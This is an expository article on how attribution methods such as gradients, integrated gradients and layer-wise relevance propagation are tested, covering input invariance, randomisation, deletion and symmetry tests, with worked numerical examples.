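# Invariance and Randomisation Tests for Neural Network Attribution Methods Such as LRP

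## What does an attribution method compute, and how can it be tested without a known right answer?

An attribution method scores each input feature of a trained model by how much it contributed to one of the model's outputs. In an image classifier, the features are pixels and the output is the score of a class such as "boat"; in a text classifier, the features are words. The scores for one input make up an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which people usually view as a heatmap over the image. Researchers draw these maps mostly for neural networks, which have too many learned weights for a person to read. They use the maps to check whether a network relies on sensible features, or to find patterns in scientific data.

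Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The correct scores are almost never available to settle such disagreements, so researchers test the methods indirectly. They change the input or the network in a way that has a known effect, and check whether the scores respond as they should. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, has failed some of these tests, and its defenders have replied that the tests are flawed.

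### Gradients and integrated gradients

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. One neuron with two inputs and no bias is enough to show what the main methods compute:

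$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$$

At the input $x = (3, 2)$ the weighted sum is $6 - 2 = 4$, so the output is 4.

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. For the example neuron, it is $(2, -1)$. A gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains that, for a network that detects cars, the gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car in the first place. Multiplying each gradient by the value of its input gives a score closer to a contribution. This method, gradient × input, gives $(2 \cdot 3, -1 \cdot 2) = (6, -2)$, so the first input added 6 to the output and the second subtracted 2.

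The two scores sum to 4, which is the output. The same holds for any ReLU network without biases, however deep. In such a network, scaling the input by a positive factor $t$ scales the output by the same factor, so $f(tx) = t f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x).$$

Biases break the scaling, so the scores then generally don't sum to the output. An attribution method satisfies completeness if its scores sum to the output, or to the difference between the output and the output at some comparison input.

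Gradients have a weakness that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1 the function climbs from 0 to 1, and after that it is flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero. Gradient × input therefore gives the only feature a score of zero, although that feature took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ (a comparison input, such as a black image) to the actual input:

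$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

With baseline 0, the slope of the flat-topped function is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. In practice, programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the path. The method satisfies completeness because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. For the example neuron with baseline $(0, 0)$, the gradient is $(2, -1)$ along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives the same scores as gradient × input, $(6, -2)$. Other baselines can give different scores.

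### LRP and its rules

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different route. LRP treats the output as a quantity of relevance and passes it backward through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input features. Write $a_j$ for the activation (the output) of neuron $j$ in one layer, $w_{jk}$ for the weight that connects it to neuron $k$ in the layer above, and $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ for what $j$ contributes to $k$. If $k$ has relevance $R_k$, the basic rule divides it in proportion to the contributions:

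$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}} R_k$$

In LRP, the relevance leaving a neuron equals the relevance entering it, like current at a junction in an electrical circuit. Because this rule applies at every layer, the input scores sum to the output. This property is completeness, which is called conservation in LRP.

The basic rule, LRP-0, can produce very large relevances when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. Suppose the inputs of the example neuron were $(3, 5.9)$. The contributions would be 6 and −5.9, so the denominator would be 0.1. If the neuron were part of a larger network and received a relevance of 1, its two inputs would get 60 and −59. The other rules limit this effect in different ways, and they also differ in how they treat negative contributions. In the table, a superscript plus keeps only the positive part of a number and a superscript minus only the negative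 part. The last column applies each rule to the example neuron at $(3, 2)$ with relevance 4.

| Rule | Share of $R_k$ that goes to input $j$ | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $z_{jk} / \sum_j z_{jk}$ | (6, −2) |
| LRP-ε | $z_{jk} / (\sum_j z_{jk} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign of the sum})$ | (4.8, −1.6) with ε = 1 |
| αβ rule | $\alpha z_{jk}^+ / \sum_j z_{jk}^+ - \beta z_{jk}^- / \sum_j z_{jk}^-$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ | (8, −4) with α = 2, β = 1 |
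| z+ rule | $z_{jk}^+ / \sum_j z_{jk}^+$, the αβ rule with α = 1, β = 0 | (4, 0) |
| γ rule | $a_j(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+) / \sum_j a_j(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)$ | (4.8, −0.8) with γ = 1 |

The same neuron at the same input thus gets five different pairs of scores. The z+ rule gives the second input a score of zero, although that input lowered the output by 2. The αβ rule with α = 2 gives it twice the score it gets under LRP-0. The γ rule equals LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches the z+ rule as γ grows.

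The value of ε is usually much smaller than 1. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets it to 0.001. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) notes that a larger value leaves relevance only on the stronger connections.

A user can apply different LRP rules to different layers. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review by LRP's developers, recommends the γ rule for the lower convolutional layers of an image network and LRP-0 or LRP-ε for others. Some of these choices are based on experience. For example, Montavon and colleagues report that the αβ rule with α = 2 worked well on the image network CaffeNet, while the z+ rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Some of the rules can also be derived from a Taylor expansion of each neuron around a chosen root point.

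Conservation holds only approximately in most real networks. In the table, the LRP-ε scores sum to 3.2 because ε absorbs the remaining 0.8. A bias can also absorb relevance, which then reaches no input feature. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes a software package for these methods, gives rounding errors as another cause, since relevances in very deep models can grow so large that the computer's arithmetic loses precision.

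More importantly, a map can satisfy conservation and still be wrong. Bach and colleagues showed this themselves with a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. This rule would give the example neuron's inputs 6/8 and 2/8 of the output, or $(3, 1)$. The scores sum to 4 as required, but the second input has a positive score even though it pushed the output down.

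*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three other methods that appear in most of the tests. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but, at each ReLU on the backward pass, sets the signal to zero wherever it is negative or the neuron was inactive. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting attribution maps, which removes much of the speckle from a plain gradient map.

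### Why a strange map proves little

If a classifier labels a photograph "horse" and the heatmap is brightest over a copyright notice, the attribution method may be at fault, or the heatmap may be correct. Montavon and colleagues describe a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, that recognised horses mostly by a copyright tag found on many of the horse pictures. A neural network with similar accuracy on the same class relied on the outline of the animal. Deleting the tag from the test images would have lowered the first model's accuracy and left the second unaffected, but nobody would have known to try this without first considering that the strange heatmap might be correct.

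It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong map because it looks sensible. Wang and colleagues describe a model that classifies a husky as a wolf because there is snow in the background. A map that highlighted the dog would look sensible to almost anyone, but it would be wrong because the model relied on the snow.

So judging a map by eye requires knowing what the model relies on, which is what people draw the map to find out. Expert labels have the same problem, because the expert would also have to understand how the network decides. Completeness is also a weak test, because it gives one equation with as many unknowns as there are features. On the example neuron, every pair of numbers that sums to 4 satisfies it. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that no empirical test they could think of could separate three sources of error: artefacts from altering the data, a misbehaving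 model and a misbehaving attribution method. They looked instead for axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have.

### Tests that need no right answer

An attribution method can be tested without a known right answer by changing something that cannot matter and requiring the attribution map to stay the same. For example, an experimenter can shift every input by a constant and adjust the first layer's biases so that the rest of the network receives exactly what it received before. Input invariance requires the map to stay the same under this kind of change. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to have the same map, even if their internal wiring differs. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that credit for an output depends only on how the output relates to the inputs, so the wiring is irrelevant. Training could also have ended at either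 set of weights by accident.

Montavon and colleagues proposed a looser version called continuity, which requires that two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs get nearly identical maps. Their example is a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. At $(3, 2.99)$ gradient × input gives $(3, 0)$. At $(2.99, 3)$ it gives $(0, 3)$, so all the credit moves from one input to the other although the output is still 3. The z+ rule gives roughly $(1.5, 1.5)$ at both points. They found the same contrast when they moved a handwritten digit across the field of view of a trained network. The gradient-based methods' scores changed sharply, while LRP's changed fairly smoothly.

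The converse test is to change something essential and check that the map changes too. In a randomisation test, the experimenter replaces the learned weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and measures how similar the new map is to the old one. In a related version, the experimenter retrains the network on data with shuffled labels. If the map barely changes in either case, it cannot depend much on what the network had learned. A milder change is to explain a different class, such as "cat" instead of "dog" for a picture that contains both. A method is class-sensitive if its map changes in response.

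A more direct approach is to remove features and measure how the output changes. The leave-one-out score of a feature is the drop in the output when only that feature is removed. If removing means setting to zero, then without $x_1$ the example neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2) = 0$, a drop of 4, and without $x_2$ it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(6) = 6$, a drop of −2. The scores $(4, -2)$ measure the effect of each removal exactly, but they sum to 2 rather than the original output of 4. They fail completeness because ReLU cuts off part of the effect of losing $x_1$. In images, single pixels tend to have leave-one-out scores near zero even where the dog as a whole decides the output, because a dog is still recognisable without one or two of its pixels. Experimenters therefore often remove whole patches, which is called occlusion.

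The deletion test, also known as pixel-flipping, removes features cumulatively:

1. Compute the attribution map and sort the features by score.
2. Remove the feature with the highest score and record the output.
3. Continue down the list until no features remain.
4. Plot the recorded outputs and compute the area under the curve.

A fast drop, and so a small area, suggests that the features with the highest scores matter to the output. The test can also remove the least relevant features first, and with a good map the output should then stay high for as long as possible. Some researchers report the area between the two curves. With the scores $(6, -2)$, the example neuron's output is 4, 0, 0 when the most relevant feature is removed first and 4, 6, 0 when the least relevant is removed first.

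Every pair of scores in the table, as well as the faulty $(3, 1)$, ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$ and would produce these same two curves. The deletion test depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a wrong sign or size. The result also depends on what replaces a removed pixel, since a picture full of black squares is unlike anything in the training data.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* reported this test in 2020 on two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, filling the removed areas with plausible surroundings. Occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP all did much better than removal in random order. Integrated gradients lowered the output fastest at first, then stalled. In one picture of a Swiss mountain dog, removing the top 10% of pixels destroyed most of the class score while the dog still looked almost intact. LRP and occlusion were slower but kept removing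 evidence until none was left, so which method did best depends on how much of the image has been removed.

Finally, experimenters can create a known right answer. For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol in which researchers insert a shortcut word into the training data, verify that the trained model uses it, and then check whether the attribution method ranks that word near the top. Without the verification step, a poor result could again be due to the model rather than the attribution method.

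In the sciences, the known answer can come from equations. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable example of chaos. They computed reference attributions by applying the formulas for the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients directly to the governing equations, and compared these with the maps from the network. The methods fell into three groups, each containing its own reference: plain gradients, gradient × input with LRP, and the methods with an explicit baseline. Plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with the gradient × input group when the signs of the scores were taken into account (between −0.08 and 0.02). The LRP results also depended on the choice of rule. LRP-ε and the γ rule correlated with gradient × input at 0.95, but a version with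 the z+ rule in one layer correlated at only 0.68.

Higgs and colleagues conclude that each reference is a right answer only for the family of methods it matches, and that no single true explanation exists. Their comparison is not a clean test of the methods, because a mismatch with the physics may still come from the network rather than the method. The network forecast almost perfectly, yet its scores could depart most from the physics where its forecasts were best. A function can have nearly the right values but the wrong slopes, and a method that reports those slopes correctly will disagree with the equations.

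### Necessary conditions and rankings

Invariance and randomisation tests check a necessary condition, a property that every acceptable method must have. Failing a test rules a method out, provided that the condition is in fact necessary and the experiment measured it correctly. Passing does not show that the method is acceptable. For example, a procedure that returned the same grey square for every input and network would pass all the invariance tests, and one that filled the map with random noise, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass the randomisation test. Sarpong and Commey call randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, and Wang and colleagues hold the same view of the axioms.

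The deletion test scores attribution methods and ranks them by score. The top-ranked method may still be poor, and another metric may reverse the ranking. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked first on one metric often ranked last on another.

The two are easy to confuse because a randomisation test also yields a number, the similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. A larger change in the maps does not show that a method is better, since the noise generator's maps would change more than those of nearly every real method.

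## Does the explanation stay the same when the input changes in a way the model ignores?

A programmer can adapt a network that reads pixel brightness as a number from 0 to 1 so that it reads a number from −1 to 0 instead, without changing any of its predictions. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether attribution maps also stay the same after this change, and found that the maps from several popular methods, including LRP, did not. They concluded that a reliable method must meet this requirement, called input invariance. Other researchers have since disputed what the failures mean, and have extended the idea to symmetries such as moving or flipping an image.

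### Shifting the inputs and the biases together

The test compares two networks. The first is an ordinary trained network. To make the second, the experimenter picks a constant vector $m$, adds it to every input, and compensates in the first layer. A first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ gets the new bias $b - w \cdot m$, so it computes

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b,$$

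which is the same as before. Every later layer then receives the same numbers too, so the second network's output at $x + m$ equals the first network's output at $x$. Because this holds for every $x$, the gradients are also equal. The two networks have identical weights and differ only in the biases of the first layer.

The example neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, outputs 4 at $(3, 2)$. Adding $m = (-1, -1)$ changes the input to $(2, 1)$. Since $w \cdot m = -2 + 1 = -1$, the bias rises from 0 to 1, and the new neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(4 - 1 + 1) = 4$. The gradient is still $(2, -1)$, but gradient × input changes from $(6, -2)$ to $(4, -1)$. The new scores sum to 3 instead of 4 because the bias contributes 1 to the output and belongs to no input feature.

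For LRP, the result depends on the rule and on how it treats the bias. If LRP-0 counts the bias as a contribution, the inputs get $(4, -1)$ and the bias gets the remaining 1. If it divides the relevance among the inputs alone, as in the formula that Kindermans and colleagues use, it splits a relevance of 4 in proportion to contributions of 4 and −1, which gives about $(5.3, -1.3)$. These scores sum to 4 again, but both differ from the original $(6, -2)$.

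The z+ rule, applied to the inputs alone, happens to give $(4, 0)$ both before and after this shift, but a larger shift changes the result. With $m = (-4, -4)$, the input is $(-1, -2)$, the contributions are −2 and 2, and the new bias is 4. The output is still 4, but the rule now gives $(0, 4)$, so all the relevance moves from the first input to the second.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

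Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in white on black. Their first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and took pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). After ten passes through the data, it reached 98.3% accuracy. For the second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and adjusted the biases to compensate. This network therefore had the same accuracy without any training. They then drew the heatmaps of both networks side by side.

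| Method | Shift of every pixel by −1 | Shift by a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet | Same map | Same map |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Map changes | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Map changes | Map changes |
| LRP | Map changes | Map changes |

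Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation pass because the input affects them only by determining which neurons are active, and the shift changes neither the active neurons nor the weights. PatternNet, which replaces the weights on the backward pass with patterns estimated from the training data, also passes for this reason. PatternAttribution belongs to deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), the theory from which several LRP rules derive. It passes because it learns its root point from the covariance of the data, which does not change when a constant is added to every input.

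Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline but failed with a baseline of zeros. For the black baseline, Kindermans and colleagues filled an image with the smallest pixel value in the dataset. The shift changes this value from 0 to −1, so the baseline moves with the data and the difference $x - x'$ stays the same. The baseline of zeros stays at 0, which is a white image in the second network's encoding, so the difference changes.

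LRP failed because it measures contributions from zero. Kindermans and colleagues describe it as deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) with a root point of zero. Higgs and colleagues likewise class LRP and gradient × input as implicit-baseline methods, since both use zero as the baseline without letting the user set it.

With gradient × input, the two encodings produce almost complementary maps, because any pixel with the value 0 gets a score of 0. In the first encoding, these are the black background pixels, so only the strokes of the digit can get nonzero scores. In the second, they are the fully white pixels of the strokes, so the nonzero scores can appear in the background instead. The blank background in the first heatmap is therefore not evidence that the network ignores the background, since multiplying by zero would produce it whatever the network did.

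*Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) describes the same problem in Rectified Gradients, a modified gradient method. The method's maps did not highlight dark areas of an image, even where those areas were relevant to the class. Rescaling the images only changed which colour value the maps failed to highlight, while dropping the multiplication by the input removed the problem.

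Kindermans and colleagues found that combining SmoothGrad with another attribution method did not change whether that method passed the test.

### Making a cat appear in the explanation

Kindermans and colleagues next added a checkered pattern to all the images, so that the shift varied across pixels, and again adjusted the biases to compensate. The pattern then appeared in the heatmaps of gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients, even with a black baseline, because their black baseline has one value for the whole image and can account for a uniform shift but not a pattern.

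The example neuron shows this. Suppose both features have a minimum of 0 in the data, so that the black baseline is $(0, 0)$ and integrated gradients gives $(6, -2)$. After a shift by $m = (1, -1)$, the input is $(4, 1)$ and the bias is −3. The smallest value in the data is now −1, so the black baseline is $(-1, -1)$. On the path from there to the input, the neuron is inactive for the first half and active for the second. The scores are $(5 \cdot 2 \cdot \tfrac12,\ 2 \cdot (-1) \cdot \tfrac12) = (5, -1)$. They still satisfy completeness, but they differ from the scores of the equivalent original neuron.

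A shift can also be designed to produce a particular explanation. Let $s$ be the map that someone wants gradient × input to give for a chosen image $x$. Because the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ does not change under the shift, it is enough to solve $\nabla f(x) \odot (x + m) = s$, where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The solution is

$$m = \frac{s}{\nabla f(x)} - x,$$

with the division also entry by entry. To give the example neuron's second input a score of 3 and its first input nothing, one needs $m = (0/2 - 3,\ 3/(-1) - 2) = (-3, -5)$. The shifted input is $(0, -3)$, the bias is 1, the output is still 4, and gradient × input gives $(0, 3)$.

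Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the desired map for an MNIST digit. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 per pixel so that the heatmap would show the digit as well as the cat. The cat was still visible in the maps of gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline, but PatternAttribution was unaffected.

An attack of this kind is unlikely, because the attacker would have to control both the data preprocessing and the network's biases. But the experiment shows that these scores can depend on details of the encoding that don't affect any prediction. Kindermans and colleagues add that a person would notice a cat in a heatmap, but might not notice a similar distortion in the explanation of an audio or language model.

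### Should the baseline move too?

One objection is that the maps should differ, because a zero baseline represents a different image after the shift. It is a black image for the first MNIST network and a white one for the second, so integrated gradients measures the change from black to the digit in one case and from white to the digit in the other.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) require that a feature's score not depend on its zero point or units, provided that the input, the baseline and the function all change together. They call this affine scale invariance. In their example, a model's temperature feature should receive the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

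Suppose a model's output is half the temperature in Celsius. At 20 °C the output is 10, and gradient × input gives the temperature a score of 10. In Fahrenheit the input is 68 and the slope is $0.5/1.8 \approx 0.28$, so the score is about 18.9, and a bias of −8.9 brings the output back to 10. If the input is instead measured from an explicit baseline of 10 °C, or 50 °F, the score is the same in both units, $0.5 \cdot 10 = 5$ in Celsius and $0.28 \cdot 18 \approx 5$ in Fahrenheit.

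Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the formal statement, correcting a slip in two earlier papers. Let $T$ multiply one feature by a nonzero number $c$ and add $d$. For an attribution method $A$, an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a function $F$, the requirement is

$$A(x, x', F) = A\big(T(x),\ T(x'),\ F \circ T^{-1}\big).$$

The function $F \circ T^{-1}$ undoes the change of units and then applies $F$. A constant shift is the special case with $c = 1$, applied to each feature in turn. In that case, $F \circ T^{-1}$ is the second network in the test of Kindermans and colleagues. The only difference is that they kept the baseline at zero, while affine scale invariance shifts the baseline along with the input.

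Integrated gradients satisfies this version for every baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proved it for a class of methods that includes the Aumann–Shapley cost-sharing rule, the economic counterpart of integrated gradients. Multiplying a feature by $c$ multiplies its distance from the baseline by $c$ and divides the slope by $c$, so the two effects cancel. Adding a constant changes neither the distance nor the slope. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the property also holds for integrated gradients averaged over a distribution of baselines.

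Integrated gradients passes the test for every $m$, including the checkered pattern and the cat, if the user shifts the baseline along with the data. For the example neuron with $m = (-1, -1)$, the zero baseline becomes $(-1, -1)$. The input minus the baseline is still $(3, 2)$, so the scores are still $(6, -2)$.

The objection therefore works as a defence of integrated gradients, but it does less for LRP and gradient × input. Those methods offer no baseline to shift, so users would first have to change the method, for example by multiplying the gradient by $x - x'$ instead of $x$. The result is still a useful practical warning about integrated gradients, because a user who changes the encoding of the data but keeps a default baseline of zero will get a different explanation of the same prediction.

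Kindermans and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Many of the failing methods pass if users normalise the data in a way that cancels the shift before computing the attributions. Subtracting the average training image, pixel by pixel, would cancel a shift by any constant vector $m$, because the average also shifts by $m$. Subtracting one average brightness from the whole image would cancel only a uniform shift. Kindermans and colleagues do not consider normalisation a general solution, because it would not undo some other transformations.

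Normalising also doesn't establish that the reference point is a good one. Subtracting the average image makes zero represent that average, so LRP and gradient × input measure contributions relative to it. Everyone who normalises the same way will get the same map, but a different reference point might be more informative.

### Why a map cannot contain everything

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give a different reply to the test. They argue that researchers expect two incompatible properties from an attribution map, completeness and what they call weak dependence on the input. Weak dependence applies to piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks. It means that within any one linear piece, the map may depend on the weights and biases of that piece but not on the exact position of the input.

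They prove that no attribution map can satisfy both requirements for all such networks. The reason is that a linear function of $D$ features has $D + 1$ parameters ($D$ weights and one bias), but a map has only $D$ numbers to represent them.

To illustrate the conflict, they use a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are greater. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the point $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(4, 4)$ at $(2, 2)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$. The larger attribution shifts from $x_2$ to $x_1$, although at all three points the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. The first result is misleading as a guide to what would change the output at that point, but it correctly divides up the total change from the baseline, because $x_2$ contributed more on the way to $(1.5, 1.5)$.

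Srinivas and Fleuret describe input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence, and conclude that failures like those in the MNIST experiment may be unavoidable for complete methods. This conclusion is too strong for constant shifts, because integrated gradients is complete and passes the test when its baseline moves with the data. Their theorem rules out only complete maps whose scores, like a gradient, are constant within each linear piece, and the scores of integrated gradients vary within a piece.

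Their own proposal is to give scores to the biases as well as the inputs. For any ReLU network,

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k},$$

where $k$ runs over all the biases in the network. For the shifted example neuron, the first sum is $4 - 1 = 3$ and the second is 1. This accounts for the missing 1, but it does not make the scores invariant. Before the shift the inputs had 4 and the bias had 0, so the division between them still depends on the encoding.

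The share that goes to biases may be substantial in real networks. Srinivas and Fleuret count the running averages in batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations, as implicit biases. They observed that these are often much larger than the explicit biases.

The methods that pass also have a drawback. Adding a constant to the network's last bias does not change the gradient, even if the constant is so large that it dominates the output. Gradients are invariant to the compensating biases in the MNIST test partly because they are insensitive to some biases in general, including ones that affect the output.

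### From shifts to symmetries

In the constant-shift test, the experimenter must alter the network to cancel the change in the input. Some networks need no alteration because their architecture ensures that certain input changes don't affect the output. For example, a network that treats a 3D object as an unordered set of points gives the same output regardless of the points' order. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) develops tests for such networks.

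They consider a group $\mathcal{G}$ of symmetries, such as all the reorderings of a set of points or all the translations of an image that wraps around at the edges. Write $gx$ for the input $x$ after the symmetry $g$. The network $f$ is invariant if $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every $g$ and $x$. What this implies for an explanation $e(x)$ depends on the type of explanation:

- An attribution map should be equivariant, $e(gx) = g\,e(x)$, meaning that it moves along with the input. If a heartbeat recording shifts by one second, the highlighted part should also shift by one second.
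- An explanation that is not tied to positions in the input should be invariant, $e(gx) = e(x)$. Examples are a list of the most influential training examples or of the human concepts present in an image.

Two scores measure how nearly an explanation meets these conditions:

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} s\big[e(gx),\ g\,e(x)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Inv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} s\big[e(gx),\ e(x)\big].$$

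Here $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of symmetries and $s$ measures similarity. For numerical scores, $s$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and for categories it is the fraction of entries that agree. A score of 1 means that the condition holds exactly for that input.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that many attribution methods are equivariant whenever the network is invariant. For a plain gradient, this follows from differentiating $f(gx) = f(x)$, as long as the symmetry preserves lengths and angles. Integrated gradients and gradient × input need two further conditions. First, the symmetry must only rearrange the features, because these methods multiply two vectors entry by entry, and a transformation that mixed the entries would not commute with that product. Second, the baseline $x'$ must be invariant, meaning $gx' = x'$. These two conditions are also sufficient for methods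 that replace one feature at a time with its baseline value and record the change in the output.

The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows why the baseline matters. Its output does not change when the two inputs are swapped, so the scores should simply swap with them. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, which the swap also leaves unchanged, they do: integrated gradients gives $(3, 0)$ at $(3, 2)$ and $(0, 3)$ at $(2, 3)$. With the baseline $(0, 1)$, it gives $(1.5, 0.5)$ at $(3, 2)$. The scores at $(2, 3)$ should then be $(0.5, 1.5)$, but they are $(0, 2)$.

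The cosine similarity between these last two vectors is 0.95. Every method scores 1 when the input is left unchanged, and averaging the two values gives an equivariance score of 0.97. So a method can score close to 1 even when a feature loses all its credit.

A single-colour image is a translation-invariant baseline, but the average training image generally is not. The average was a good baseline in the constant-shift test because it shifts with the inputs for any $m$. A baseline can therefore make a method robust to one irrelevant change but not to another.

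Transforming the baseline together with the input solves this problem, as it did for the constant shift. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves that a variant of integrated gradients is equivariant in this sense under reflections and rotations by multiples of 90°. In the $\max$ example, swapping the baseline's entries to get $(1, 0)$ gives the correct scores, $(0.5, 1.5)$.

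### Which methods respected the symmetries?

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested twelve explanation methods of all types on networks from the literature. In five of their datasets the network was exactly invariant:

| Data | Symmetry | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings (ECG) | Shifts in time | Convolutional |
| Molecules, as graphs | Reordering of the nodes | Graph network |
| 3D objects, as point clouds | Reordering of the points | Deep Set |
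| Film reviews | Reordering of the words | Bag-of-words |
| Pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) | Shifts of the image | Convolutional |

They computed the scores on 433 to 1,000 test examples per dataset. For the molecules and the 3D objects, there were far too many possible reorderings to try them all, so they sampled 50 at random for each example.

Two attribution methods, Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation, consistently failed. Both use random baselines, which the symmetries change. In one case, shifting a picture left the network's probability for "T-shirt" exactly the same but visibly changed the Gradient SHAP map. Because the network was exactly invariant, the method must have caused the change. Among the other types of explanation, those that compare the losses on training examples were always invariant, while those that rely on a network's internal activations were invariant only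 when the activations came from an invariant layer.

These theorems do not cover LRP in general. Kindermans and colleagues note that LRP is equivalent to gradient × input under specific circumstances. The guarantee carries over in those cases because the implicit zero baseline stays the same however the features are rearranged. *HiLRP* (2026) adapts LRP to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence, and gives a conditional theorem for its own rules.

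An equivariant map can still be a poor explanation. An edge detector that didn't use the network at all would produce the same outlines wherever the object was, and would score 1 for wraparound shifts. Crabbé and van der Schaar present their scores as one criterion among several for this reason. Equivariance also doesn't imply continuity. Gradient × input treats the two inputs of $\max$ symmetrically but fails Montavon and colleagues' continuity test.

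### Networks that are only nearly symmetric

Few image classifiers are exactly invariant, so Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested networks built or trained to be nearly invariant. In one experiment, they removed the pooling step that makes a convolutional network invariant to position and trained the network on randomly shifted copies of the data. Its predictions were almost invariant, but its attribution maps were much less equivariant. In another, they followed an image network during training. Its predictions stayed almost invariant to rotations and reflections throughout, while its gradients lost their equivariance.

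This can happen because nearly equal outputs, as in the Lorenz-63 forecasts, do not guarantee similar slopes. If a symmetry changes a network's output by $0.01 \sin(1000x)$, the output never moves by more than 0.01, but the slope can change by as much as 10. A gradient map that reflects this change may be a poor guide to which features the prediction relies on. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn against assuming that a method robust for an invariant network will also be robust for a nearly invariant one.

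Vision transformers have this problem by design. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that cutting an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels breaks translation equivariance, since a small shift moves parts of an object into different patches. Its remedy is to transform the image many times, compute a map for each version, move the maps back into alignment and average them:

$$\bar{e}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n^{-1}\, e(g_n x).$$

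It uses 50 random combinations of rotations by up to 10°, shifts by up to 5% of the image and left-right flips. The approach comes from *DAVE* (2026), which averages over small transformations to keep the part of an attribution map that moves consistently with the image and suppress the rest.

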